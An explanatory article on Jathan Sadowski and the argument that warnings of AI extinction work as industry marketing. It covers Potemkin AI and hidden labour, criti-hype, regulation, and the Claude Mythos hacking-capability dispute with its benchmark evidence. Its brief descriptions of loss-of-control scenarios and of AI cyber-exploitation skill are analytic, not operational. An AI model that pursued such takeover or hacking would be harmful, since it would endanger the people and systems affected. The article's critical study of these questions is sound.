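# Jathan Sadowski's argument that AI existential-risk talk serves industry hype

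## Who Jathan Sadowski is and what he has said about AI doom

Jathan Sadowski, an American technology scholar at Monash University in Melbourne, is one of the critics associated with the argument that warnings about artificial intelligence wiping out humanity work as advertising for the industry. Several of the people who give these warnings run companies that build AI. According to the argument, a product that might end the world must be very powerful, so the fear helps sell it to investors, customers and governments. Sadowski has certainly attacked the AI companies' promises, but it is harder to establish whether he has made the advertising argument himself.

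### Career, books and podcast

Sadowski studies the political economy of technology, which means asking who owns a system, who profits from it and whose labour keeps it going. He received his doctorate from Arizona State University in 2016 and is now a senior lecturer in Monash University's Faculty of Information Technology. His main research subject, judging by his Monash profile, is insurance, not AI companies. From 2022 to 2024 he held a fellowship to study "insurtech", the use of digital technology in insurance. A second fellowship, from 2026 to 2029, covers how insurers and risk modellers arrive at their claims about climate risk, and what this means for vulnerable communities. In Monash's *Everyday Insurtech* he calls insurance "a major form of governance in our lives".

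Sadowski's work also deals with forecasts of disaster, such as estimates of climate risk. He asks who produces these estimates and whom they serve, without supposing that climate change is made up. So when he asks AI companies similar questions, that alone doesn't mean he denies that AI is dangerous.

His first book, *Too Smart* (MIT Press, 2020), treats "smart" devices as instruments of profit and control. University of California Press published his second, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, in 2025, with chapters on innovation, data, labour, landlords, risk and futures. Sadowski told Justin Hendrix (2025), in a Tech Policy Press interview titled *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, that *Too Smart* had given readers conclusions and that he wanted the new book to teach them how to reach their own. The mechanic of the title looks past the marketing to see what a machine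 really does, while the Luddite asks whose purposes it serves and whether it should exist.

Sadowski traces his idea of the mechanic to his upbringing. He was born on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi, went to high school in South Dakota and was the first in his family to go to college. His father was a shipyard electrician and his stepfather a carpenter and mason. A science teacher who also ranched cattle taught him to weld during lunch hour. Sadowski argues that technology companies have since deliberately taken this kind of knowledge away from people, using legal and digital locks that, for example, stop farmers from repairing their own tractors. All his later remarks on AI show a distrust of anything that makes a machine look mysterious.

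In the same interview, Sadowski says that capitalism and the technology industry were never separate, and he rejects the theory that capitalism corrupted a once-decent industry. He thinks the big technology firms behave as leading capitalist firms have for three hundred years. This kind of explanation relies on what a firm stands to gain and doesn't require showing that a particular executive is lying.

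He has also hosted a weekly podcast, *This Machine Kills*, with the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. since well before the second book. The hosts bill it as "agitprop against innovation and capital". Podfriend listed 483 episodes in June 2026, and about every other episode is available in full only to paying subscribers. Much of Sadowski's commentary on AI comes from conversations on the podcast, which makes it hard to separate his views from his co-host's.

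### Existential risk and the statement of 2023

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), a hostile account of the ideas around it. In the best-known AI version, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that rivals people at nearly every intellectual task. The system then improves itself until nobody can stop it, and it pursues aims incompatible with human ones. Here, a doom narrative means any public account in which advanced AI may cause extinction or something comparably bad.

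Much of the early thinking about this danger came from people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity could last for millions of years, extinction would cancel an enormous number of future lives, and even a small reduction in its probability looks very valuable. Longtermism spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It also had rich backers. Current Affairs reports that the institute Bostrom founded at Oxford received large sums from Elon Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Critics saw a danger in the philosophy itself. Schneier on Security (2023), the site of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argued that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice people alive today to head off a prophesied catastrophe. (Schneier was a guest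 on This Machine Kills in February 2026, to talk about democracy.)

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that made a specialist worry front-page news. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) counts some 300 AI experts among the signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies competing to build the technology. Their names helped a lot to make people suspicious. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, also signed. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a university professor, and neither was running a company that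 sold a chatbot.

The warnings have continued since then. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) wrote that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the size of the audience.

AI safety is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and corporate power. The labels are rough and some people work on both, but the two communities often quarrel, sometimes sharply. An essay in Scientific American, for example, accused corporate labs of using phrases like "existential risk" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Sadowski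 works mostly on the subjects of AI ethics, although his politics are much more radical than that label suggests.

### What he has said, in order of date

The record starts in August 2022, when This Machine Kills devoted episode 185 to effective altruism and longtermism. That was three months before ChatGPT came out and nine months before the heads of AI companies signed a public statement warning about extinction.

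Sadowski has come closest to making the advertising argument in print in an essay for the news site Futurism. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us credits him with the essay in the notes to *How to See Tech Like a Luddite w/ Jathan Sadowski*, an interview that The Nation (2025) dates to 16 January 2025, so the essay had appeared by then. beSpacific's *AI Is Like Tinkerbell* reproduces the opening. Sadowski says companies and their investors promise better workers, faster learners, and then software agents that take over most jobs, all leading to "a cyber-god in the form of artificial general intelligence". He compares the boom to the fairy in *Peter Pan*, who stays alive only as long as the audience believes in her and claps.

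Sadowski's list of promises includes machines taking people's jobs, which most readers would see as a threat but which is good news for employers. So he treats at least one frightening forecast as part of a sales pitch. Extinction is different because it is of no use to any customer, and the opening of the essay does not mention it.

Two weeks after the Tech Won't Save Us episode, Tech Policy Press published Sadowski's conversation with Hendrix, in which he again used the image of a god. Hendrix asked whether the public was waking up to criticism of the technology industry. Sadowski thought it was, mainly because the industry's leaders had "kneecapped" themselves. They had spent years pushing cryptocurrency and digital collectibles, he said, and after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in a vast fraud, they moved straight on to AI and announced that they were "on the path to creating the techno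 cyber God". In his account, the public had already stopped taking them seriously when it heard them talk about world domination.

If anything, this remark counts against the advertising argument, though people sometimes read it as a statement of that argument. Sadowski was saying that the grandest claims had damaged the companies' credibility, which successful advertising would not be expected to do. One possible reply draws on the same interview, where he says that the push behind the AI boom comes from the companies, their investors and the management consultants who tell everyone else not to be left behind, rather than from consumers. A claim could put off the public and still influence those people. But Sadowski doesn't draw that connection himself, and the god he makes fun of is one the companies promise, not one that anybody in the interview warns against.

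From the summer of 2025, the evidence is mostly podcast notes. The hosts write them as "we", so the opinions belong to the show, not just to Sadowski.

A few of the 2025 episodes come close to the subject. In July, discussing the Trump administration's AI plan, the hosts called competition with China "endlessly convenient" and pointed out that an arms race with no finish line cannot be won. They were arguing that a fear serves the industry, but the fear was of a rival country. An August episode, "The Launch of a Stillborn God", covered the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 and the gap between what the industry claims and what it delivers. The hosts were judging one model, and much stronger ones have come out since. The September episode described three camps of AI boosters in Silicon Valley: believers in AGI, people who would rather sell existing systems for everyday business, and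 people who see a power struggle with China. The episode's notes don't include people who warn of extinction, though they would belong on this list if the hosts considered them boosters.

Three episodes from 2026 deal with companies and claims that matter more directly to the argument.

Episode 447, in March, covered the dispute between Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon over contracts for AI weapons and surveillance, and over which uses the companies could rule out. In their summary, carried on Podfriend, the hosts said the parties disagreed about what the technology can currently do, and hardly at all about the ethics of AI in war. They warned listeners against seeing Amodei as "a righteous purveyor of resistance tech". Amodei had signed the 2023 statement, and the episode's reading list included "The Adolescence of Technology", his long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. This is the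 closest the hosts come on the podcast to saying that a reputation for caution is good for business. But they meant that Anthropic benefits from looking virtuous, while the advertising argument requires that its warnings make its product look powerful.

In April, for episode 453, the hosts went through *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, an OpenAI paper with proposals for the economy and public safety during a "transition toward superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. They found "moments of insidiously clever thinking" in it among many dull ideas that OpenAI had repackaged as new. Their episode title, "Super 'Intelligent' Industrial Policy", puts *intelligent* in scare quotes. A critic could easily go on to argue that a company which announces an upheaval gets to help write the rules for it, but the hosts' summary doesn't make that argument.

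Episode 458, in May, was about people who believe that chatbots are conscious, among them the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had written about conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The hosts said that some of these people have been seduced, some are hedging their bets in a kind of Pascal's wager, and some "just keep lying to prop up an industry". Whichever explanation applied, they recommended answering any claim that AI is inevitable or already here with "Prove it", a demand that would apply equally to a forecast of extinction. Only the last of the three explanations involves bad faith, however. If the same explanations applied to doom, many believers could be honest, and the advertising argument could take a weaker and more plausible form than the one in which executives make the whole thing up.

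### How much of the argument is his own

No passage has been found in which Sadowski says that warnings of extinction are marketing, including in the Tech Policy Press interview and the podcast's notes from July 2025 to June 2026. Other critics have said so directly. One wrote in Undark, "Doomsaying is great marketing," reasoning that a technology able to end human existence must seem important, and so must the people working on it. The argument attributed to Sadowski is therefore partly a reconstruction, though much of it is his. He argues that companies sell a future as though it had already arrived, that the boom depends on belief, and that AGI is the largest of the promises. The claim that a threat of extinction serves the same purpose as a promise comes from other people, or from readers who have combined his points.

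Sadowski may well have made this argument on his podcast, which runs to hundreds of hours, much of it for subscribers. He would most likely have done so in spring 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. His book is another possible source, since it has chapters on both risk and futures, and its reviewers describe views that would fit the argument. Forelle (2026), in the *International Journal of Communication*, reports that the chapter on labour finds exploited human work behind nearly every promise of automation. Red Pepper's reviewer praises Sadowski because he "never deifies technology" and takes care not to spread stories of its inescapable power. That caution would give him reason to dislike doom narratives for exaggerating what machines can do, which is different from arguing that companies profit from them.

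Sadowski's position hardly changed in the sixteen months between the Tinkerbell essay and the "Prove it" episode. He continued to argue that the companies claim far more than they can show and that the public should refuse to take their word for it. In May 2026 the podcast was still attacking effective altruists, this time for treating data centres like pieces in an empire-building strategy game. The latest of this evidence dates from early June 2026, three months before Coxon's resignation, so it does not show how Sadowski responded to Coxon's warning.

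## Potemkin AI and the selling of expected futures

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Sadowski published "Potemkin AI" in *Real Life*. The essay uses the term for systems that their makers present as automated but that depend on hidden human labour. The name refers to the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. The concept supports the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products, because a system that needs hidden workers to function is not close to taking over the world. How strongly it supports that suspicion depends on which AI systems rely on such labour.

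### The Turk and its descendants

Sadowski starts with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770. It was a wooden cabinet with a carved figure in a turban seated behind it. Before each exhibition Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the gears and levers. A human chess master hid behind them and worked the figure with magnets and levers during the game. The machine toured Europe and America and played against Napoleon.

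The essay's other historical example is a mechanical duck that the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. It seemed to eat, digest and excrete, but the food went into one container and the excrement came from another, which Vaucanson had filled beforehand. The duck was a fake even though nobody was hidden inside it, and a machine that does what its owner says can still rely on hidden workers. Sadowski tends to treat faked capability and hidden labour as the same thing, but his first modern case fits hidden labour much better than faked capability.

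That case is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform on which employers post small jobs, such as tagging pictures, and workers around the world do them for tiny payments. Sadowski cites a study that put the median wage at about $2 an hour. He uses the platform to illustrate the profit motive. Software could not yet do these jobs reliably, and admitting this would have hurt a start-up's sales pitch, so cheap labour filled the gap in the meantime. Amazon, he concedes, doesn't hide that people do the work. His complaint, which he takes from the scholar Lilly Irani, is that the design lets employers command people as if they were running a program. A customer who buys the work and sells the result as AI does hide the workers, and so resembles Kempelen more than Amazon does.

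Sadowski illustrates the power motive with street surveillance in China, where cameras could reportedly recognise a jaywalker, show the offender's details on a screen and send a text message with a fine. He quotes a New York Times report that found much of the wider system to be a patchwork, with teams of people sorting photographs by hand while the authorities tried to convince the public that the high-tech version already existed. He compares the effect to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave as though they are always watched because they never know whether a guard is looking. People know that human analysts get tired and miss things, so they are more likely to obey if they believe that a tireless machine is watching. The state then gets some of the benefit of the machine before anyone has built it. This is the most relevant of his examples to AI doom, because the audience fears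 the machine and that fear is useful to its owner.

The makers of a Potemkin system lie about how it works, as Kempelen did when he opened the doors and offered a false explanation. In a black box, by contrast, the inputs and outputs are visible but the workings are hidden. A company can make a black box by describing its algorithm only in jargon or by claiming it as a trade secret.

Two other terms overlap with Sadowski's. The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation", in her essay "The Automation Charade", for supposed automation that leaves people doing the work, often for less money or none. At a self-service checkout, for example, the customer knowingly does the cashier's job. "Ghost work" comes from a 2019 book by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri, and refers to the undervalued labour of building and maintaining automated websites and apps, which can involve plenty of such work and still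 perform exactly as advertised. The Social Science Research Council's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* counts workers who pretend to be AI as only one of three layers of invisible work, alongside the unpaid work of users and the exploitation of vulnerable communities around the world.

Sadowski and his co-host Ongweso have been less strict about this. In their notes to *Potemkin AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast This Machine Kills, they present all three terms as names for one concept. This matters because ghost work is easy to find, and finding it doesn't prove that a machine is fake.

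Sadowski limited his claim in 2018, writing that AI research as a whole was not an elaborate plot to put up a façade. He named a colleague, Kazjon Grace, as one of many researchers doing useful work without overpromising. He also denied that the problem was a few bad actors in a healthy industry. He was troubled less by whether AI works than by the hype around it and the aims of its funders, who wanted to replace human decisions and get more out of human labour.

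He returned to the idea in "Planetary Potemkin AI: The Humans Hidden inside Mechanical Minds", a chapter in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Work in the Planetary Market* (MIT Press, 2022), a book about online labour around the world.

### Selling a future that has not arrived

The 2018 essay also offers an explanation of why investors keep funding systems that do not yet work. They hope AI will bring lower labour costs and exponential growth. Investment leads to promises, promises lead to branding, and branding attracts more investment, until the bubble bursts. The industry's great fear is another "AI winter", in which disappointed funders withdraw, as they did in the 1970s. Hidden workers help to postpone this by making the product look finished. However, a company with a real product can enter the same cycle if it promises far more than the product can do.

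Seven years later, in his interview with Hendrix, Sadowski described something similar using a term from sociology, the "business of expectations". A company sells a vision of the future as inevitable or already here, and people who believe it start to adapt. A manager might buy an AI assistant and tell the staff to write their emails with it. Such changes give the technology time to start working roughly as described, and once people are used to it, they find it hard to resist even if it is no better than what they had. Sadowski therefore recommends refusing early. In his view, an employee who turns down Microsoft's Copilot and can explain why it makes the work worse is acting as a Luddite, without needing to smash any machines.

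Selling expectations is safer than selling a Potemkin system. Someone who looked behind Kempelen's gears at the right moment would have found the chess master, but nobody can inspect a product that is due in ten years. Forelle reports that Sadowski goes further in the last chapter of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, arguing that multinational companies have spent decades using visions of the future to shape the world to their benefit, and that the future has become another commodity for them to sell.

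According to Sadowski, investors hope AI will give them a "perpetual value machine". In Marx's economics, surplus value is the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost, and the employer keeps it. A perpetual value machine would produce surplus value endlessly without workers, who want wages and time off and object to very long hours. Sadowski calls the search for it quixotic. This follows from Marx's theory, because if surplus value comes only from labour, a machine that eliminates labour cannot produce any. Readers who reject that theory have no reason to think the machine impossible, but they can still accept that the hope of building it drives a great deal of spending. In a January 2025 interview, Sadowski cited an earlier Goldman Sachs estimate that close to a trillion dollars would be spent on AI infrastructure over the following few years.

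### From a hoped-for future to a feared one

Both of these ideas are about promises, and applying them to warnings is an inference that Sadowski himself doesn't make.

The inference is roughly that a company selling an expectation needs a future that sounds certain and an audience that will act on it before it arrives. That future doesn't have to be pleasant. A government that believes superhuman AI is inevitable may fund it, hurry to get it before a rival country does, or defer to the few companies that seem to understand it, and AI companies could gain from any of these. The investors Sadowski describes also dream of a system that can do everything people do without needing the people, and most stories about humanity losing control begin with such a system.

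Sadowski's example of the Chinese cameras lends this some support, since the fear they create serves whoever controls them. But a pedestrian can do little about a camera except comply, whereas a public that fears extinction can demand that the companies stop. Selling an expected future works by discouraging refusal, which a frightening forecast can easily encourage. Many warnings also come with a plea to prevent the outcome, which makes little sense if the speaker wants everyone to think it inevitable.

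Ongweso has come closer than Sadowski to connecting existential-risk talk with AI sales. In *AI Scams Are the Point*, his New Republic review of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, he lists hysteria about the existential threat of AGI together with hype and Potemkin AI. He writes that all of it builds as employers, governments and militaries buy the technology, but he doesn't show that the fear causes the sales.

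### Which systems are fakes

If the leading AI systems were Potemkin systems, warnings about their power would be wrong. Fakes of the kind Sadowski described do still turn up. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. The app offered to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. Saniger told investors that its AI did this without human help, apart from certain "edge cases", and he raised more than $40 million.

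According to the indictment, the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the automation figures and told employees that they were a trade secret. In Sadowski's terms, this would be passing off a Potemkin system as a black box. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent. Fortune (2025) adds that The Information had reported the use of human labour in 2022, well before the charges.

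Nate's alleged deception was possible because a person can buy a pair of trainers online about as well as a machine can. It would not work for a task that people can't do at the speed the machine is supposed to manage, and the leading models of 2026 do such tasks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. Dozens of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did this in 11 days. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, more than a million a day, which is faster than a hidden office of mathematicians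 could have worked.

The result is also very hard to fake. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that the agents relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and left no unproved placeholders. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran a separate checking program on it. "It checks out," he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026). An internal model produced the September proof, but by November Anthropic had repeated the work with a model it sells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof using an early version of the model.

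Buzzard made two other remarks that a sceptic could use. He said that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work, because it faithfully follows the early human literature on the proof. He also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than the £1 million he was given for five years. Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. So the achievement depended on a lot of earlier human thought and probably a lot of money. But building on proofs that mathematicians have published is very different from having a mathematician secretly do the machine's work. A more serious limit is that Lean could check every step, whereas most of what AI companies promise can't be checked this way, including their forecasts of AGI.

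Driverless cars are a mixed case. Sadowski included them in his 2018 list because companies were using remote drivers and even human drivers disguised as car seats. Fortune reported that by November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But in November California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure.

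Waymo still has remote staff who advise a car when it meets something confusing, and human workers label the pedestrians and road signs in the data that self-driving cars learn from. If the remote staff steered the cars, Waymo would be a modern Mechanical Turk, but Waymo says that they only give advice and that the car drives itself. When Sadowski told Hendrix about a crowd that had smashed a Waymo and set it on fire, he called it an autonomous vehicle and didn't mention a hidden driver.

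Hidden labour is the part of Sadowski's idea that still applies to the most advanced systems. The Social Science Research Council describes workers, usually in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who generate and label training data for less than $2 an hour. Reporting for the Pulitzer Center found people at Mindrift, a platform that supplies such work, waiting weeks or months for tasks. They earned nothing while they waited, because Mindrift pays only for tasks completed accurately. A spokesperson said that the supply of tasks varies with demand. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in The New Republic, say that many data-labelling companies have recruited prisoners and people in refugee camps.

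Richard Kirk, of the University of California, Los Angeles, draws a much stronger conclusion from this kind of labour, writing that a model appears intelligent "only because thousands of humans have already evaluated and shaped its ...". But as the word "already" implies, these people have done their part before a customer types anything, whereas Kempelen's chess master had to be in the cabinet during the game. The trained model can then do things that none of them could do. A company that keeps quiet about these workers is hiding how much it depends on them and how badly it may be treating them. That is a good reason to distrust the company, but not to think that the model is weaker than it looks.

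## How a warning of extinction could help to sell AI

A company profits from a promise when people pay early for something it has not yet built. To show that AI companies can profit from a threat as well, a critic needs three premises:

1. AI companies gain when investors and governments believe that their systems are immensely powerful.
2. A public warning that AI could cause extinction spreads that belief.
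3. The warning also turns regulation towards future harms and away from present ones.

If all three are true, doom narratives serve the industry. Several critics other than Sadowski supply these premises. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, came close to making the whole argument in a 2023 essay for Undark. He wrote that reducing bias, surveillance and energy use takes staff and money, whereas action against extinction might amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. He also thought American policymakers who believe AI could end the world might avoid regulating it, for fear that China would develop such powerful AI first.

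### Benefit, sincerity and truth

Even if this argument is right, the executives may believe their own warnings and the danger may be real, though people who accept the argument often go on to deny one or the other. A company that sells flood insurance gains when homeowners worry about floods, but its managers may worry about floods too, and its profits don't affect whether the river rises.

Calo called doomsaying great marketing, but he knew many of the people who signed the 2023 extinction statement and thought most of them "genuinely concerned". Separately, he thought the risk was low because he saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to a system that could form a hostile intent. That argument may be wrong, but it does address the technology. Even proof that an executive privately dismisses a danger he exaggerates in public would not settle whether the danger is real.

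Self-interest is a reason to trust a person's word less. If Sam Altman's belief in the danger were the only evidence for it, his position at OpenAI would matter a great deal, but it matters less when other people can check the reasoning. Anyone who expects AI to be the most powerful technology in history also has a reason both to fear it and to start a company that builds it, so we would expect a sincere founder's fears to match the sales pitch.

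In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode attributes the most dramatic warnings to two groups. Some come from engineers who have scared themselves with "their own algorithmic card tricks", and others from executives who want to oversell their software and frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. In his account, only the executives are dishonest, though warnings from either group would produce much the same headlines.

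### Hype, and criticism that feeds it

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as a force that drives investment and always benefits some people at the expense of others. According to a commentary on The State of AI, a threat could attract investment because a technology that could end the world could presumably also take over every job and workflow, so its market would have no upper limit.

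Alarm about disinformation on Facebook is an older example of the same pattern. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who pointed out that this alarm supported Facebook's own sales pitch, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anybody of anything.

It is much harder to show that warnings have brought in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction also grew. They found no evidence that the talk caused the funding. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, because it excited investors and alarmed people who worry about AI.

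Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that attacks an industry's hype but also depends on it and helps spread it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the idea to an essay he posted on Medium and applies it to talk of AI doom.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example from emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces. In 2021, US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents in public with great accuracy. The science behind the software is poor, so he was crediting it with an ability it doesn't have. Legislators who shared his worry might ban the software at protests but still allow it in job interviews and criminal investigations, where it harms people because it doesn't work. Vendors could then cite the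 ban as evidence that their product works.

Stories about AI doom can spread in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines one told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari about GPT-4. His version closely matches the one in OpenAI's system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures. Both versions leave out the human prompts and interventions that helped the model. The magazine suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy", which in this case came from a critic of the industry.

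However, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates. If emotion recognition worked as advertised, Merkley would have been right. So a critic who calls an extinction warning criti-hype assumes that AI lacks the power described, and needs separate evidence for that. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some evidence in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and very little discussion of the infrastructure and institutions that a runaway system would depend on. These findings are a reason to doubt the papers, whether or not anyone profits from them.

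### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners, who received $100 million in usage credits. On 9 June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

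The April warning was about hacking, not extinction, but many critics thought it was the same sales technique. In *The AI Mythos*, Jim Naureckas (2026) quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that the industry had previously called its products too dangerous to release. Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

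Altman agreed with the critics. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic was in fact giving its partners $100 million in free credits, although that is also a good way to win large customers. Altman has given many frightening warnings himself, so he may know how well they work, but he also runs a rival company and had a motive to belittle Anthropic's warning.

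Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, treats finding a software flaw and exploiting a known one as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

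The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the cyber capabilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'".

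So a customer who treated the warning as an advertisement would have learned something true about the product and something that may have been overstated. The sale in June does not settle the motive, because a company might delay a sale for two months either to create scarcity or, out of caution, to give defenders a head start. It would help to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up in those two months and how well the safeguards on Fable 5 work.

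Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond the evidence. This fits the premise that warnings lead people to believe the product is powerful. But by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, a result most advertisers would not want from their advertising.

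### From present harms to future ones

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings protect companies from regulation. He begins with the heads of several US cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the scientific findings on smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. In March 2026, for example, experts for Meta and YouTube testified in court that the evidence of addictive design was too weak. Even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe.

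Sadowski writes that AI executives are doing something new by talking up a catastrophe that has not happened, which makes present harms look small and makes the executives look like the only people able to control the technology. He notes that when Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, none of the executives who signed stopped work. He also recalls that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed rail project in California.

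Kayser-Bril's evidence that the strategy worked is mainly its timing. An American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 discuss the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. He doubts that anyone planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story was effective and kept telling it.

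This doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the speech, and would have changed official lists of risks even without the warnings. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, which includes rules on discrimination and other present harms.

The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually minimised the dangers of their products, so an industry that exaggerates them departs from the usual pattern. One possible reply is that the admission does AI companies little harm. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes cause cancer would have faced claims from people who were already ill, whereas extinction is a future harm that nobody can yet sue over.

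According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped to draft California's bill SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any then known. The bill would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made large companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he said it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller models. They add that he signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes. Here the extinction warning put the companies at risk of liability, and it didn't stop the governor from acting on existing problems.

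Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They are not neutral either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased data from a training set might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

### An experiment on distraction

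*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim directly with three survey experiments on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

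Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with short lead texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

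The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This modestly supports the premise that warnings make AI seem powerful, at least to ordinary readers and in its power to do damage.

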